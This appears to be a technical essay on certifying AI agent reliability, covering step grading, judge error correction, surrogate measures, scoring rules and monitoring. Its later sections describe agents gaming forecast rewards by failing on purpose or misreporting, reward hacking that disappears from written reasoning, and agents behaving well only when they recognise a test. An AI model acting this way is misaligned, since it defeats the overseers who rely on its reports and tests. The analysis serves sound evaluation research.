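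The same problem affects step forecasts. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent with two steps that depend on the same coin flip, so each succeeds half the time. A forecast of 50% for each step is perfectly calibrated, and the product is 25%. But the true success rate is 50% if both steps succeed on heads, and zero if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails. Multiplying the forecasts gives the right answer only if each one is conditional on the earlier results. Once the first step has succeeded, the correct forecast for the next is 100% if both succeed on heads and 0% if they succeed on opposite sides.

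Splitting avoids much of this problem because it continues from states that the agent reached itself. If the agent accepted the task in a saved conversation, the next stage starts with that acceptance. This may be one reason the milestone estimates of Højmark and colleagues agreed so well with strict grading. Splitting wouldn't help with a cause outside the saved state, such as a website security fault that is present only on some days.

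Splitting also requires the agent to pass the first milestone at least once. The Gemini models never did, so an evaluator could test their later milestones only from prepared states. The bounds that look strongest come from records with no successes, and for those records the evaluator can't check the transport assumption because the agent reached no states of its own to compare with the prepared ones.

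### Bounds that allow any dependence

Nuclear safety engineers have a similar problem when they can't test all the parts of a protection system together. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) derives a bound for this case that holds regardless of how the failures of different parts are related.

The method uses component tests that had no failures. For each set of components that would make the system fail if they all failed, the engineer adds up the number of tests run on those components. If the smallest of these totals is N, the system's failure probability is at most ln(1/α)/N at confidence 1 − α. The table applies this bound, at 95% confidence, to 3,000 tests divided equally among three components with different software.

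| The system fails if | Bound on its failure probability |
| --- | --- |
| All three components fail | 0.10% |
| Any two fail | 0.15% |
| Any one fails | 0.30% |

Testing the whole system 3,000 times would also give 0.10%, so component tests are never better than whole-system tests under this method. An equal division isn't always best. *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2022) uses linear programming to find the best plan for any arrangement of components.

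For a dangerous task, an agent passing a milestone corresponds to a component failing, and the agent must pass all four milestones to complete the task. The relevant total is therefore all 40 tests, which gives a bound of ln(40)/40, or about 9%. This is almost the same as the 8.8% from 40 complete attempts, so the entire improvement from 8.8% to 1 in 16,600 comes from assuming that the milestones don't share a hidden cause.

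The same reasoning applies to reliability when a developer adds a safeguard, because a bad result then requires two mistakes. Suppose a second model reviews the agent's work. In testing, the agent completes 100 tasks without an error, and the reviewer catches all 100 errors that the developer planted in randomly chosen tasks. Multiplying the two error rates puts the chance of a bad result below 1 in 4,500 at 95% confidence. If the agent's errors could fall on exactly the tasks where the reviewer would miss them, the bound rises to 1.5%, the same as for 200 complete episodes without a failure.

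Littlewood and Strigini noted that even separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so two copies of one model may well share blind spots. To justify the stronger figure, the developer would have to measure how often the reviewer catches errors the agent makes by itself, but a reliable agent makes very few of them.

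## Grading the quality of individual steps

If a person, a program or another model grades every step, a 25-step episode yields 25 grades as well as one outcome. Whether those grades help certify the agent depends on what they measure and how often they are wrong.

### Validity, progress and permission

A grade can measure three things about a step. A step is valid if it was reasonable given what the agent knew. It makes progress if it raises the chance of success, q_t. It is permitted if it breaks no rule set by the user or the company. A step can easily meet one of these standards and fail another.

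| Step | Valid | Makes progress | Permitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests the right web page, but the site is down | Yes | No | Yes |
| Guesses the cause of a bug without evidence, and is right | No | Yes | Yes |
| Restarts a stuck server with a password from another user's files | Yes | Yes | No |

An agent can take many correct steps in a run that fails and still make mistakes in one that succeeds. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had experts label 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs by five models. In failed runs, the share of correct steps ranged from 25.5% on HotpotQA to 64.3% on BFCL, a test of function calling. In successful runs, 3.8% to 14.0% of steps were incorrect. The labels mix the three senses, because an "incorrect" step may contain a factual error, break a policy or repeat an action that has already failed.

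An agent can complete a task and still take steps it wasn't permitted to take. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) had GPT-5 check runs by three models on τ-bench for six kinds of violation, such as acting against company policy or inventing a price. Between 27% and 78% of the successful runs contained at least one. In the retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 succeeded more often than Kimi-K2-Thinking (68% compared with 61%), but less often when only successes without a violation counted (16% compared with 27%). The researchers read all 131 airline successes that GPT-5 had flagged and confirmed about 94% of them. This check can't show how many violations GPT-5 missed, because it covered only flagged runs.

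Grades for progress are limited in a different way, because their sum over an episode gives no more information about the success rate than the outcome and the starting chance of success do. A perfect progress grade would be the change in the chance of success, q_t − q_{t−1}. Over an episode these changes add up to Y − q₀, the outcome minus the starting chance. An agent that starts at 70% and succeeds gets a total of +0.30, whether it takes 5 steps or 50. A developer can still use the individual grades to find which step ruined a run.

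### From mathematics to agents

Process supervision, which trains a model on grades for its steps, became prominent through work on mathematics. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) summarises the two best-known results. Uesato and colleagues found in 2022 that feedback on final answers could produce a similar rate of wrong answers to feedback on steps, but that correct reasoning required feedback on steps. Lightman and colleagues found in 2023 that step feedback trained better verifiers than outcome feedback did. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labelled steps. A model trained on such labels to score each step is called a process reward model.

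Grading is simpler in mathematics because permission rarely matters and a wrong step does no lasting damage. Fan and colleagues point out that a model can often correct a faulty derivation, but an agent can't unsend an email.

### How accurately models grade agents' steps

Fan and colleagues asked 20 models to label each step as correct, neutral or incorrect. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning on, agreed with the human label on 81.6% of steps. It correctly located the first error, or correctly reported that there was none, in 65.8% of runs. Marking every step correct would have matched roughly 63% of the labels, and two human experts working separately agreed on 89.1%. When the models were wrong, they were usually too generous, and they had particular trouble telling harmless exploration from error.

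After an error, the experts also marked every later step that depended on it as incorrect, until the agent fixed the problem or moved on. One early mistake can therefore count as ten incorrect steps. This rule also favoured agents that gave up early. The agent with the lowest success rate of the five had a relatively high share of correct steps, because it often stopped before it could build on its mistakes.

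Graders do worse when errors are rare. For *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people label all 5,634 steps in 278 runs by agents that operate computers through screenshots. About 500 steps were errors. The best grader found 43.0% of them, and 48.7% of the steps it flagged were errors. That works out to about 440 flagged steps, so counting flags would give an estimated error rate of 7.8%. This is close to the true 8.9% only because the missed errors and false alarms nearly cancel. The researchers selected runs that were hard for their own grader to judge, so ordinary runs should be easier.

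Newer models probably grade better. *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers* (2026), which used similar three-way labels, found that GPT-5.5 agreed with people more often than GPT-5.4 or several smaller models did. Long runs remain a problem. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), models picking the better of two runs became much less accurate once the input exceeded 32,000 tokens.

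Mohammadi avoided human labels by planting the errors. The test set contained 100 correct runs of a simulated customer-support desk and 300 runs with one planted error each. In 200 of the faulty runs, the agent's final reply was the same as in the correct version, as when the agent refunded the right amount without first checking eligibility. A model that read only the request and the reply could not tell these 200 runs from the correct versions. It flagged between 34% and 76% of them, depending on the type of error, and flagged the correct versions exactly as often.

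When told to check each step, the same model flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs. It was much worse at checking the reply itself, catching only 9 of the 50 invented promises that Mohammadi had added. Zero false alarms in 100 runs is also compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. If 5% of runs were faulty, a 3.6% rate would make almost half of the model's flags false.

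### When false alarms outnumber failures

Let f be the true share of faulty steps. The grader's sensitivity s is the probability that it flags a faulty step, and its specificity c is the probability that it passes a sound one. The share of steps it flags is then, on average,

f·s + (1 − f)(1 − c).

Suppose 0.5% of an agent's steps are faulty, and the grader catches 90% of those but also flags 2% of sound steps. In 100,000 steps, the evaluator would see the following.

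| Steps | Number | Flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty | 500 | 450 |
| Sound | 99,500 | 1,990 |
| All | 100,000 | 2,440 |

The observed failure rate is 2.44%, almost five times the true one, and 82% of the flags are false. A flawless agent would still show a rate of 2%, so grading more steps could not certify a failure rate below that. The problem is worse for whole episodes, because 40% of flawless 25-step episodes would contain at least one false alarm if false alarms are independent.

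An evaluator who knows s and c can solve the formula for f:

f = (observed rate − (1 − c)) / (s + c − 1).

Here this gives (0.0244 − 0.02)/0.88, or 0.5%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on medical screening. People have to measure s and c by checking steps themselves, and small errors in c can change the result a lot. If the evaluator thinks the false-alarm rate is 2% when it is really 2.5%, the corrected failure rate will be about twice the true one.

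*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the variance of the corrected estimate, which we can use to calculate the cost. Suppose the evaluator wants a standard error of 0.1 percentage points and the grader can label unlimited steps for free.

| Method | Steps that people must check |
| --- | --- |
| Correct the grader's count with measured s and c | about 26,000 |
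| Ignore the grader and count faults in a random sample | about 5,000 |

Using the grader takes five times as much work, because people have to measure its 2% false-alarm rate precisely, and that takes more checks than measuring a 0.5% failure rate with the same precision. Prediction-powered inference, which weights the grader's verdicts by how informative they are, would reduce the 5,000 checks to about 4,200. These figures assume that steps are independent, so correlation between steps in the same episode would raise them.

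Lee and colleagues give a formula for when the correction saves human work. With a grader that is right 98% of the time on both faulty and sound items, it does so only if the failure rate is between 2.2% and 97.8%. At a failure rate of 0.5%, the grader would have to be right about 99.5% of the time. Model graders are therefore most useful for measuring agents that still fail fairly often.

A less laborious way to use a grader on rare failures is to have people check every step it flags. In the example, they would check 2,440 steps, discard 1,990 false alarms and confirm 450 faults. False alarms then take time to check but no longer distort the result. The number of faults the grader missed remains unknown. If its sensitivity could be anywhere from 50% to 100%, the failure rate could be anywhere from 0.45% to 0.9%. Planted faults give an estimate of sensitivity, but real faults may be harder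 to spot. The alternative is to check steps that the grader passed. Showing at 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of those are faulty takes 2,995 checks with no faults found.

### Using the same grader on a new version

Developers would like to measure a grader's error rates once and reuse them for each new version of an agent. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that this requires the grader to make the same errors on every version. Li (2026) tested that assumption in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, using 35 public submissions by one coding agent running on different models. Three language models judged whether each finished patch was correct, and the benchmark's tests supplied the true answer.

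The assumption failed for all three judges. The judges accepted patches that didn't work more often when the agent was more capable, even on the same task. This is plausible, since a stronger agent's failures tend to look more like successes. Correcting a new version's scores with error rates measured on the old version increased the comparison's average error from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points.

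The correction magnifies any change in the grader's behaviour between versions because it divides by s + c − 1. If this number is 0.5, the change counts double. Li studied judges of finished patches, but the algebra is the same for steps. In the example with 100,000 steps, suppose the new version writes in an unfamiliar style and the grader's false-alarm rate rises from 2% to 3%. With the old correction, the failure rate would appear to rise from 0.5% to 1.6%, although the new version makes no more mistakes. So people need to check a fresh sample of steps for every version that a developer wants to certify.

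### A sequential test on the grades of one run

Step grades can also warn that a run is going wrong while it is still under way. But someone who checks the grade after every step, and stops the run if it ever looks bad enough, will stop many good runs by chance. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) limits how often this happens with a sequential test that works on the scores from any grader.

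1. The developer collects a few hundred finished runs, with the grader's score for each step and the outcome of each run.
2. For each step number, the developer trains a simple classifier to estimate the chance of success from the scores so far.
3. From this estimate, the test calculates how many times more likely the scores would be in a failing run than in a successful one.
4. During a new run, the test raises an alarm if this ratio ever reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a false-alarm rate of 5%.

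Suppose 80% of runs succeed, so the odds of success are 4 to 1. If the scores lower the estimated chance of success to 30%, the ratio is (0.70/0.30) × 4 = 9.3, and the run continues. At 15%, the ratio is (0.85/0.15) × 4 = 22.7, which is above the threshold of 20, so the test raises the alarm. As in Dawid and Vovk's betting test, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 in a run that will succeed is at most 1 in 20.

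That guarantee requires the true ratios, and the classifiers only estimate them. In an experiment with chess games, which are long, the estimation errors were large enough to break the guarantee at low values of α. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore recommend a second version, which sets the threshold based on how high the ratio rose in successful runs that the classifiers were not trained on. Those runs might be unrepresentative by chance, so the guarantee holds with a probability that the developer chooses. On HotpotQA, with a very lenient limit of 50% on false alarms, this version caught 81% of failing runs and raised false alarms in 48% of successful ones. Using the grader's recalibrated scores directly caught 84% of failing runs but raised false alarms in 61% of successful ones.

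The guarantee limits only the chance that the test raises a false alarm on a run that would have succeeded. It doesn't limit how many failures the test misses, so a test that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. It also doesn't limit the agent's failure rate. Suppose an agent fails in 10 of 1,000 runs, and the test catches 8 of these failures while raising false alarms in 5% of the 990 successes. Users would then see 2 failures in about 940 completed runs, which is an improvement on 10 in 1,000. But the guarantee doesn't cover the test's success in catching 8 of 10 failures, and measuring that rate takes many failed runs, which a reliable agent rarely produces. The calibration runs must also come from the same agent and the same kind of task. A developer who has several hundred such runs with known outcomes can already estimate the failure rate by counting the failures.

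### What logs reveal about a benchmark

Reading logs can show that outcome scores are wrong, so it is useful even when nobody can turn the grades into a rate. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from several research groups. Some agents scored well because they found the benchmark's answers online or copied a bug fix from a later version of the code. Others scored badly for reasons unrelated to ability, such as missing software. In one cybersecurity test, installing the missing packages raised performance by 10%. Readers can also use logs to distinguish a coding agent that fails through a typing error from one that fails by deleting a branch of the code, although both score zero.

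Their main case study is the airline part of τ-bench, whose faulty tasks had also affected the results of Rabanser and colleagues. Kirgis and colleagues read logs from 13 models and found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. Removing those tasks raised the average pass^5 (success in all five attempts) from 20.8% to 40.0%. An evaluator who looked only at outcomes would have blamed the agents for failures that the benchmark caused.

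The size of the increase partly reflects how they looked for errors. They began with tasks that nearly every agent failed, and their instructions to the model graders covered only failed runs. Errors that let an agent pass when it should have failed would be harder to find this way, and correcting those would lower the score.

The logs also showed whether agents gave in to pressure. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to break the policy when pushed.

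Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge the objection that using a language model to read long logs brings back the problem of unreliable graders. GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 flawed tasks on their own manual list but wrongly flagged 12 others, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 but wrongly flagged 9. Human reviewers disagreed too. A team at Amazon that separately reviewed the 50 tasks by hand reached the same verdict on only 41. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the standard of proof depends on the purpose. A few confirmed cases, each easy for a person to check, are enough to show that an agent sometimes deletes databases, but to certify how often it does so, the evaluator needs the grader's error rates.

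### Heart attacks and hospital records

In one example from medicine, grading the process needed far less data than counting outcomes. Mant and Hicks (1995), in *Detecting differences in quality of care*, asked how many heart-attack patients it would take to show that one hospital treats them better than another. Trials had shown that four kinds of drug treatment, including aspirin and clot-dissolving drugs, reduce deaths. Mant and Hicks estimated that a hospital using all four whenever appropriate would lower its death rate from 30% to 14%.

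They then imagined two otherwise identical hospitals, each with 450 such patients a year. The first uses none of the treatments, and the second uses them 31% of the time, which lowers its death rate to 25%. Detecting the difference from deaths takes about 1,350 patients per hospital, or three years of data. Detecting it from treatment records takes 27 patients per hospital. If the death rates were 30% and 29%, counting deaths would take 73 years, while checking treatments would take four months.

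The example slightly overstates the advantage of process measures, because any use of a treatment is easy to detect when compared with a hospital that never uses it. If the first hospital already gave the treatments half the time, a standard sample-size calculation suggests that detecting the smaller difference would take about 1,000 patients per hospital, or just over two years. Detecting it from deaths would take roughly 60 years.

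The saving depends on the trials. Treatment records show only that one hospital gives more aspirin. The trials show that aspirin prevents deaths, and by how much, so a difference of 31 points in treatment can stand for a difference of 5 points in mortality. Mant and Hicks consider process measures inappropriate where no such evidence exists. They also point out that their measure ignores everything the trials didn't cover, such as the skill of the team that responds to cardiac arrests. A later review, *Process versus outcome indicators in the assessment of quality of health care* (2001), counts it as an advantage of outcomes that they can reflect every aspect of care.

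Evaluators of agents mostly have correlations instead of trials. Runs in which an agent writes a script to reproduce a bug may succeed more often only because bugs that are easy to fix are also easy to reproduce. But agents are much easier to experiment on than patients. An evaluator could start pairs of runs from the same state, require the script in one run and forbid it in the other, and compare the success rates. If the script raises success from 80% to 90%, about 200 runs of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference. The evaluator could then check whether a later version writes the script in a few dozen runs, but would still have to assume that the script helps the new version as much as it helped the old one.

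## How intermediate scores come to mislead

Mant and Hicks could judge hospitals by their treatment records because trials had shown that the treatments prevent deaths. In the 1980s, cardiologists relied on another intermediate measure, irregular heartbeats, without such trials. Heart-attack survivors who had these beats frequently were more likely to die suddenly, and certain drugs suppress them, so cardiologists prescribed the drugs to many patients.

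The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs saved lives. The investigators enrolled only patients whose irregular beats had already responded to a drug, then randomly assigned 1,498 of them to a drug (encainide or flecainide) or a placebo. Echt and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991 that 63 of the 755 patients taking a drug died over an average of ten months (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). The drugs improved the intermediate measure but more than doubled the death rate, even though nobody had tried to manipulate the measure.

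### Prentice's criterion

In 1989, the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for when a surrogate can stand in for an outcome. Let Y be the outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment. Besides requiring that S predict Y, the criterion demands that

P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S).

Once we know the surrogate, knowing the treatment must not help us predict the outcome. The CAST drugs violated this condition because they also affected survival in ways that the count of irregular beats didn't measure. For example, they could trigger fatal heart rhythms.

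For a step-level score, Z is the version of the agent, so two runs with the same score must have the same chance of success whichever version produced them. Suppose a coding agent is scored on whether its work passes tests it wrote itself. If a new version writes tests that check less, its passing runs may succeed less often than the old version's.

| | Old version | New version |
| --- | --- | --- |
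| Runs that pass the agent's own tests | 60% | 90% |
| Success rate of runs that pass | 90% | 65% |
| Success rate of runs that don't pass | 20% | 20% |
| Overall success rate | 62% | 60.5% |

An evaluator who applied the old relation to the new version would predict a success rate of 83%, but the new version is slightly worse than the old one. The evaluator could not detect this error from the correlation between score and outcome, because passing runs succeed more often than other runs in both versions.

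To check the criterion, the evaluator needs outcomes from the new version, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary. Even if the evaluator knows the old figure of 90% exactly, detecting a fall to 85% takes about 250 passing runs with known outcomes, enough to estimate the success rate directly. A less demanding check is to see whether the relation held across many past versions, although the next version may differ from them in a new way. Li did this kind of check on 35 submissions by one coding agent and found that the relation between the judges' verdicts and the true results did not hold.

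Choosing the version with the best score adds another error. If 20 versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the highest score will be about 3.7 points too high on average. Kim and Sandholm's value functions gave misleading results for a similar reason, because they were tuned to the same hands they were used to evaluate. Scoring the chosen version again on fresh runs removes this error, but it doesn't help if the score no longer predicts the outcome.

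### Why certain failure can score best

The problem gets worse when developers train agents on their forecast scores. Hathidara gives the expected Brier reward for an agent that forecasts its own success as

1 − Var(Y) − (c − p)²,

where p is the true chance of success and c is the forecast. The last term penalizes dishonest forecasts. Var(Y) equals p(1 − p), which is zero when the result is certain, so the agent can also raise its reward by making its result more predictable. The table shows the options of an agent that succeeds 70% of the time.

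| What the agent does | Success rate | Forecast | Expected reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tries, and forecasts honestly | 70% | 70% | 0.79 |
| Tries, and exaggerates | 70% | 95% | 0.73 |
| Improves its work | 80% | 80% | 0.84 |
| Fails on purpose, and forecasts it | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |

An agent that fails on purpose scores 0.21 higher than one that makes an honest effort. It scores the same as an agent that is certain to succeed, and deliberate failure is usually much easier to achieve than certain success. Because Var(Y) is largest at a success rate of 50%, an agent below that rate also improves its score by getting slightly worse.

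Language models learn to exploit this. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models trained on the Brier score alone or the log score alone each ended with an accuracy close to zero.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a reward for being right. The total, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes it out, is Y − (c − Y)². An honest agent then expects

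p − p(1 − p) = p².

This always increases with p, so the agent with a 70% success rate expects 0.49 for trying and 0 for failing on purpose.

If success has weight w, the honest agent's expected score is wp − p(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is below 1 − w. With a weight of one half, deliberate failure therefore beats honest effort on every task where the agent's chance of success is below 50%. Damani and colleagues point out that the log score does not reward correctness even with the added term, because its penalties have no limit. With equal weights on success and the log score, deliberate failure is the better choice whenever the agent's chance of success is below about 65%.

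Even the sound version gives a weak incentive on hard tasks. Raising the success rate from 5% to 15% increases the expected reward, p², by only 0.02, compared with 0.10 if the developer rewarded success alone. When the stated confidence is zero, a correct answer earns the same reward as a wrong one. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) call this loophole "safe failure" in *The Confidence Dichotomy*. Their reward avoids it by giving every correct answer at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0, whatever the stated confidence.

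### Predictable actions and decision scoring rules

An agent can also improve its score by choosing actions whose results are easy to predict, for example by spending its run listing directories. Training on the score would encourage this.

Economists and computer scientists have studied how advisers can score better by giving false forecasts when those forecasts guide decisions. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) adapts an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010). In a coding version of the example, an agent proposes two repairs, one with a 50% chance of working and one with a 25% chance, and its supervisor approves the repair with the higher forecast. Honest forecasts lead the supervisor to approve the better repair, and the agent's expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If the agent instead forecasts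 a 20% chance for the better repair, the supervisor approves the worse one, and the expected penalty falls to 0.19. The supervisor doesn't discover the false forecast because the better repair is never tried.

Othman and Sandholm proved that if the supervisor always follows the highest forecast, no scoring rule that treats all actions alike can prevent this. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), which studies how to score advice, explains that this is because the advice changes which results anyone observes.

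In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer worked out what an employer can reward an adviser for without encouraging bad advice. In their setting, the employer follows the recommendation and sees only its result. They prove that a rule can strictly encourage honesty about only one property of the recommended action, its expected value to the employer. Any such rule amounts to giving or selling the adviser shares in the project. An adviser that owns shares wants the project to succeed, and the number of shares it buys at the offered prices reveals how likely it thinks success is.

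The reward of Damani and colleagues turns out to be a rule of this kind. Because Y is 0 or 1, we can rewrite it as

Y − (c − Y)² = 2cY − c².

An agent that states a probability c of success in effect buys 2c shares, each worth 1 if it succeeds, for a total price of c². An agent that states 0 owns no shares, so it gains nothing from success. This is the safe-failure loophole, and giving every agent one extra share at the start would close it. The Brier reward alone gives the agent 2c − 1 shares. This number is negative for forecasts below 50%, so the agent then earns more if the task fails than if it succeeds. Oesterheld and Conitzer warn against allowing such short-selling.

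The theorem has different consequences for outcome forecasts and step forecasts. When only success matters, the expected value of an action is its probability of success, so a developer can safely reward an honest outcome forecast. Step forecasts concern other events, such as whether a command will exit without an error, so strictly rewarding their accuracy gives the agent a reason to prefer a predictable action to a better one. Developers can still record step forecasts but should be wary of training on them.

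Several remedies relax the theorem's assumptions, and each has a cost.

Boeken and colleagues show that the employer can add a bonus for accurate forecasts if the bonus is smaller than the difference in value between any two actions. If success is worth 1 and two repairs might differ by only 2 percentage points in their chance of success, the total bonus must stay below 0.02. The employer also has to know this minimum difference in advance.

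Suppose the supervisor sometimes tries the other option, picking the lower-ranked repair one time in ten, and divides each score by the probability of that choice. The expected penalty is then the sum of the penalties for both repairs, which is 0.44 for honest forecasts and 0.53 for the false one. However, someone has to carry out the worse repair. In a test that starts from saved states, this uses only computing time, but with customers' data it could do damage. If the supervisor tries an option only one time in a thousand, its score is multiplied by a thousand, which makes the average very noisy.

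The evaluator can run the chosen action at least twice from the same state, use the spread of the results to estimate how unpredictable the outcome is, and subtract that estimate from the penalty. For two runs, the corrected Brier penalty of Boeken and colleagues is (p̂ − c)² − p̂(1 − p̂), where p̂ is the share of successes and c is the stated probability of success. An agent that honestly states 70% gets a penalty of 0.09 if both runs succeed, 0.49 if both fail and −0.21 if one succeeds. If the true success rate is 70%, these average exactly zero. Certain failure, correctly forecast, also gives zero, so the agent no longer gains by failing deliberately. It doesn't gain by succeeding either, so the developer must reward success separately. The correction also at least doubles the number of runs and doesn't check forecasts for actions that nobody takes.

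**Making forecasters compete.** *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes scoring two or more forecasters against each other, so that one gains only what another loses. Steering the supervisor towards a predictable action then makes forecasting easier for all of them and gives none an advantage. The proof applies to competing forecasters in equilibrium, but two copies of one model may share mistaken beliefs, and they may not compete at all.

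### Forecasts that change their own subject

In the examples so far, the forecast affects only which action someone takes. A forecast can also change the chance that the predicted event happens. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper's AI that predicts whether customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. Readers respond to the prediction, so a higher forecast makes a bank run more likely.

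In the bank-run example, three forecasts would be honest, because announcing a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run makes that the true chance. Their expected Brier penalties are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. But announcing that a run is certain has the lowest expected penalty, 0.054, because under the example's formula it makes a run 94.6% likely. A forecaster that cared only about its score would therefore make a bank run very likely while still overstating its probability.

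A supervisor can create the same incentive by stopping any run whose forecast falls below 20% and recording it as a failure. An agent with a 40% chance of success has an expected penalty of 0.24 if it forecasts 40%. If it forecasts 0%, the supervisor stops the run and records a failure, so its penalty is 0.

A forecast can also make itself wrong. If an agent warns that it has probably misread a date format, and the warning leads it to check, the warning may turn out to be wrong. Boeken and colleagues show that in some such cases no forecast can be correct.

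For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues show how to design scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as desired, if the forecast's influence is limited. They prove this is impossible when there are three or more possible outcomes. In their simulations with an ordinary quadratic score, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common.

An evaluator can avoid the problem during a test by asking for forecasts in separate queries and never acting on them. But the certificate then describes an agent whose forecasts have no effect, while users may want forecasts so that they can step in. The evaluator could instead ask for a forecast under each possible response, such as the chance of success if the run continues and the chance if a person takes over. Each forecast then no longer affects what it predicts. However, the evaluator sees the result of only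 one response, so the agent can misreport the forecast for the other, as in the example of the two repairs.

### Written reasoning and what drives the agent

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and evaluators can read it for signs of misconduct. *CoT Monitoring* (2025), from OpenAI, found that this can work much better than looking only at actions and results for detecting reward hacking, which means getting a high reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task. GPT-4o could detect reward hacking by o3-mini, a stronger model, by reading its reasoning.

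Judging a model by its written reasoning works only as long as the reasoning reflects what the model is doing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

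If the signs of hacking in the solutions are proportional to actual hacks, the number of hacks the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled. The number it did mention fell by about 10%, so an evaluator who counted only those would have seen a slight improvement even though the total rose by a quarter. Prentice's criterion fails here too, because training changed the relation between the model's reasoning and its behavior.

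The run was small and not part of any production model. However, Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty could not affect the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports the explanation that the penalty made the model stop mentioning hacking in the first one. Google cites the incident as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

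Written reasoning can be incomplete even without such a penalty. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic put hints to the answer into test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Both models are now old, but the reasoning of newer models isn't necessarily easier to trust. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its written reasoning better than any other current model on the CoTControl benchmark. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark didn't exist yet. A model's ability to control its reasoning weakens the argument that harmful intentions would have to appear there, though it doesn't show that the model uses this ability to hide anything.

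Comparing an agent's stated probabilities with outcomes also doesn't show whether the agent used them to choose its action. For example, an agent might correctly state an 80% chance that a migration script will work, but run the script for a reason that isn't in the log. One way to find out is to change the evidence and see whether both the forecast and the action change.

### Agents that recognise a test

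Even a faithful log covers only the conditions under which the evaluator recorded it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Developers now routinely examine evaluation awareness, and Google's report has a section on it and on deliberate underperformance.

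Recognising a test does no harm if the agent would behave the same way in real use. But suppose an agent breaks its rules in 2% of episodes when it thinks it is in real use and never when it thinks it is in a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, it will break the rules in only 0.2% of them. It then has a 55% chance of completing 299 test episodes without a violation, which would earn it a certificate for a rate below 1%. If it could not recognise tests, that chance would be 0.2%. The certificate's arithmetic is correct, but it applies to the agent's behaviour in tests rather than in real use. Milestone tests depend on a similar assumption that results carry over from one set of conditions to another.

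If an agent has detected that it is being tested, collecting more intermediate data from the same tests won't help, because the detection can affect every step. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it. This result is less reassuring if the model detected that the temptation was staged.

Evaluators can rely less on artificial tests by looking at real use. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a team at Google DeepMind ran automated graders over a model's reasoning and responses to 50,000 anonymized user prompts. The team warns that many of the flags are probably false positives, which are common when imperfect graders look for rare faults. Real logs also contain few of the situations in which misconduct would be most serious.

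### From good forecasts to trustworthy conduct

People trust colleagues whose estimates keep proving right. Concluding that an agent is trustworthy because it has made thousands of accurate, honest forecasts requires at least five premises.

1. *The scored steps include opportunities for misconduct.* If a serious temptation arises in one episode in 1,000, a test of 40 episodes has only a 4% chance of containing one. The test may produce 1,000 step forecasts, but the number that matters is the number of temptations, which will probably be zero.

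2. *Trustworthy and untrustworthy agents forecast ordinary steps differently.* Predicting whether a command will work takes knowledge of software, which has nothing to do with an agent's aims. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 5% chance that an agent would abuse its access if it could gain by doing so. If such an agent forecasts ordinary steps as well as a trustworthy one, the evaluator should still put that chance at 5% after a million accurate forecasts.

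3. *Misconduct makes forecasts worse.* Accidents often do, because the agent didn't expect them. But an agent that breaks a rule deliberately can correctly predict that its command will run without an error. It may even predict better than an agent that stumbles into the same violation.

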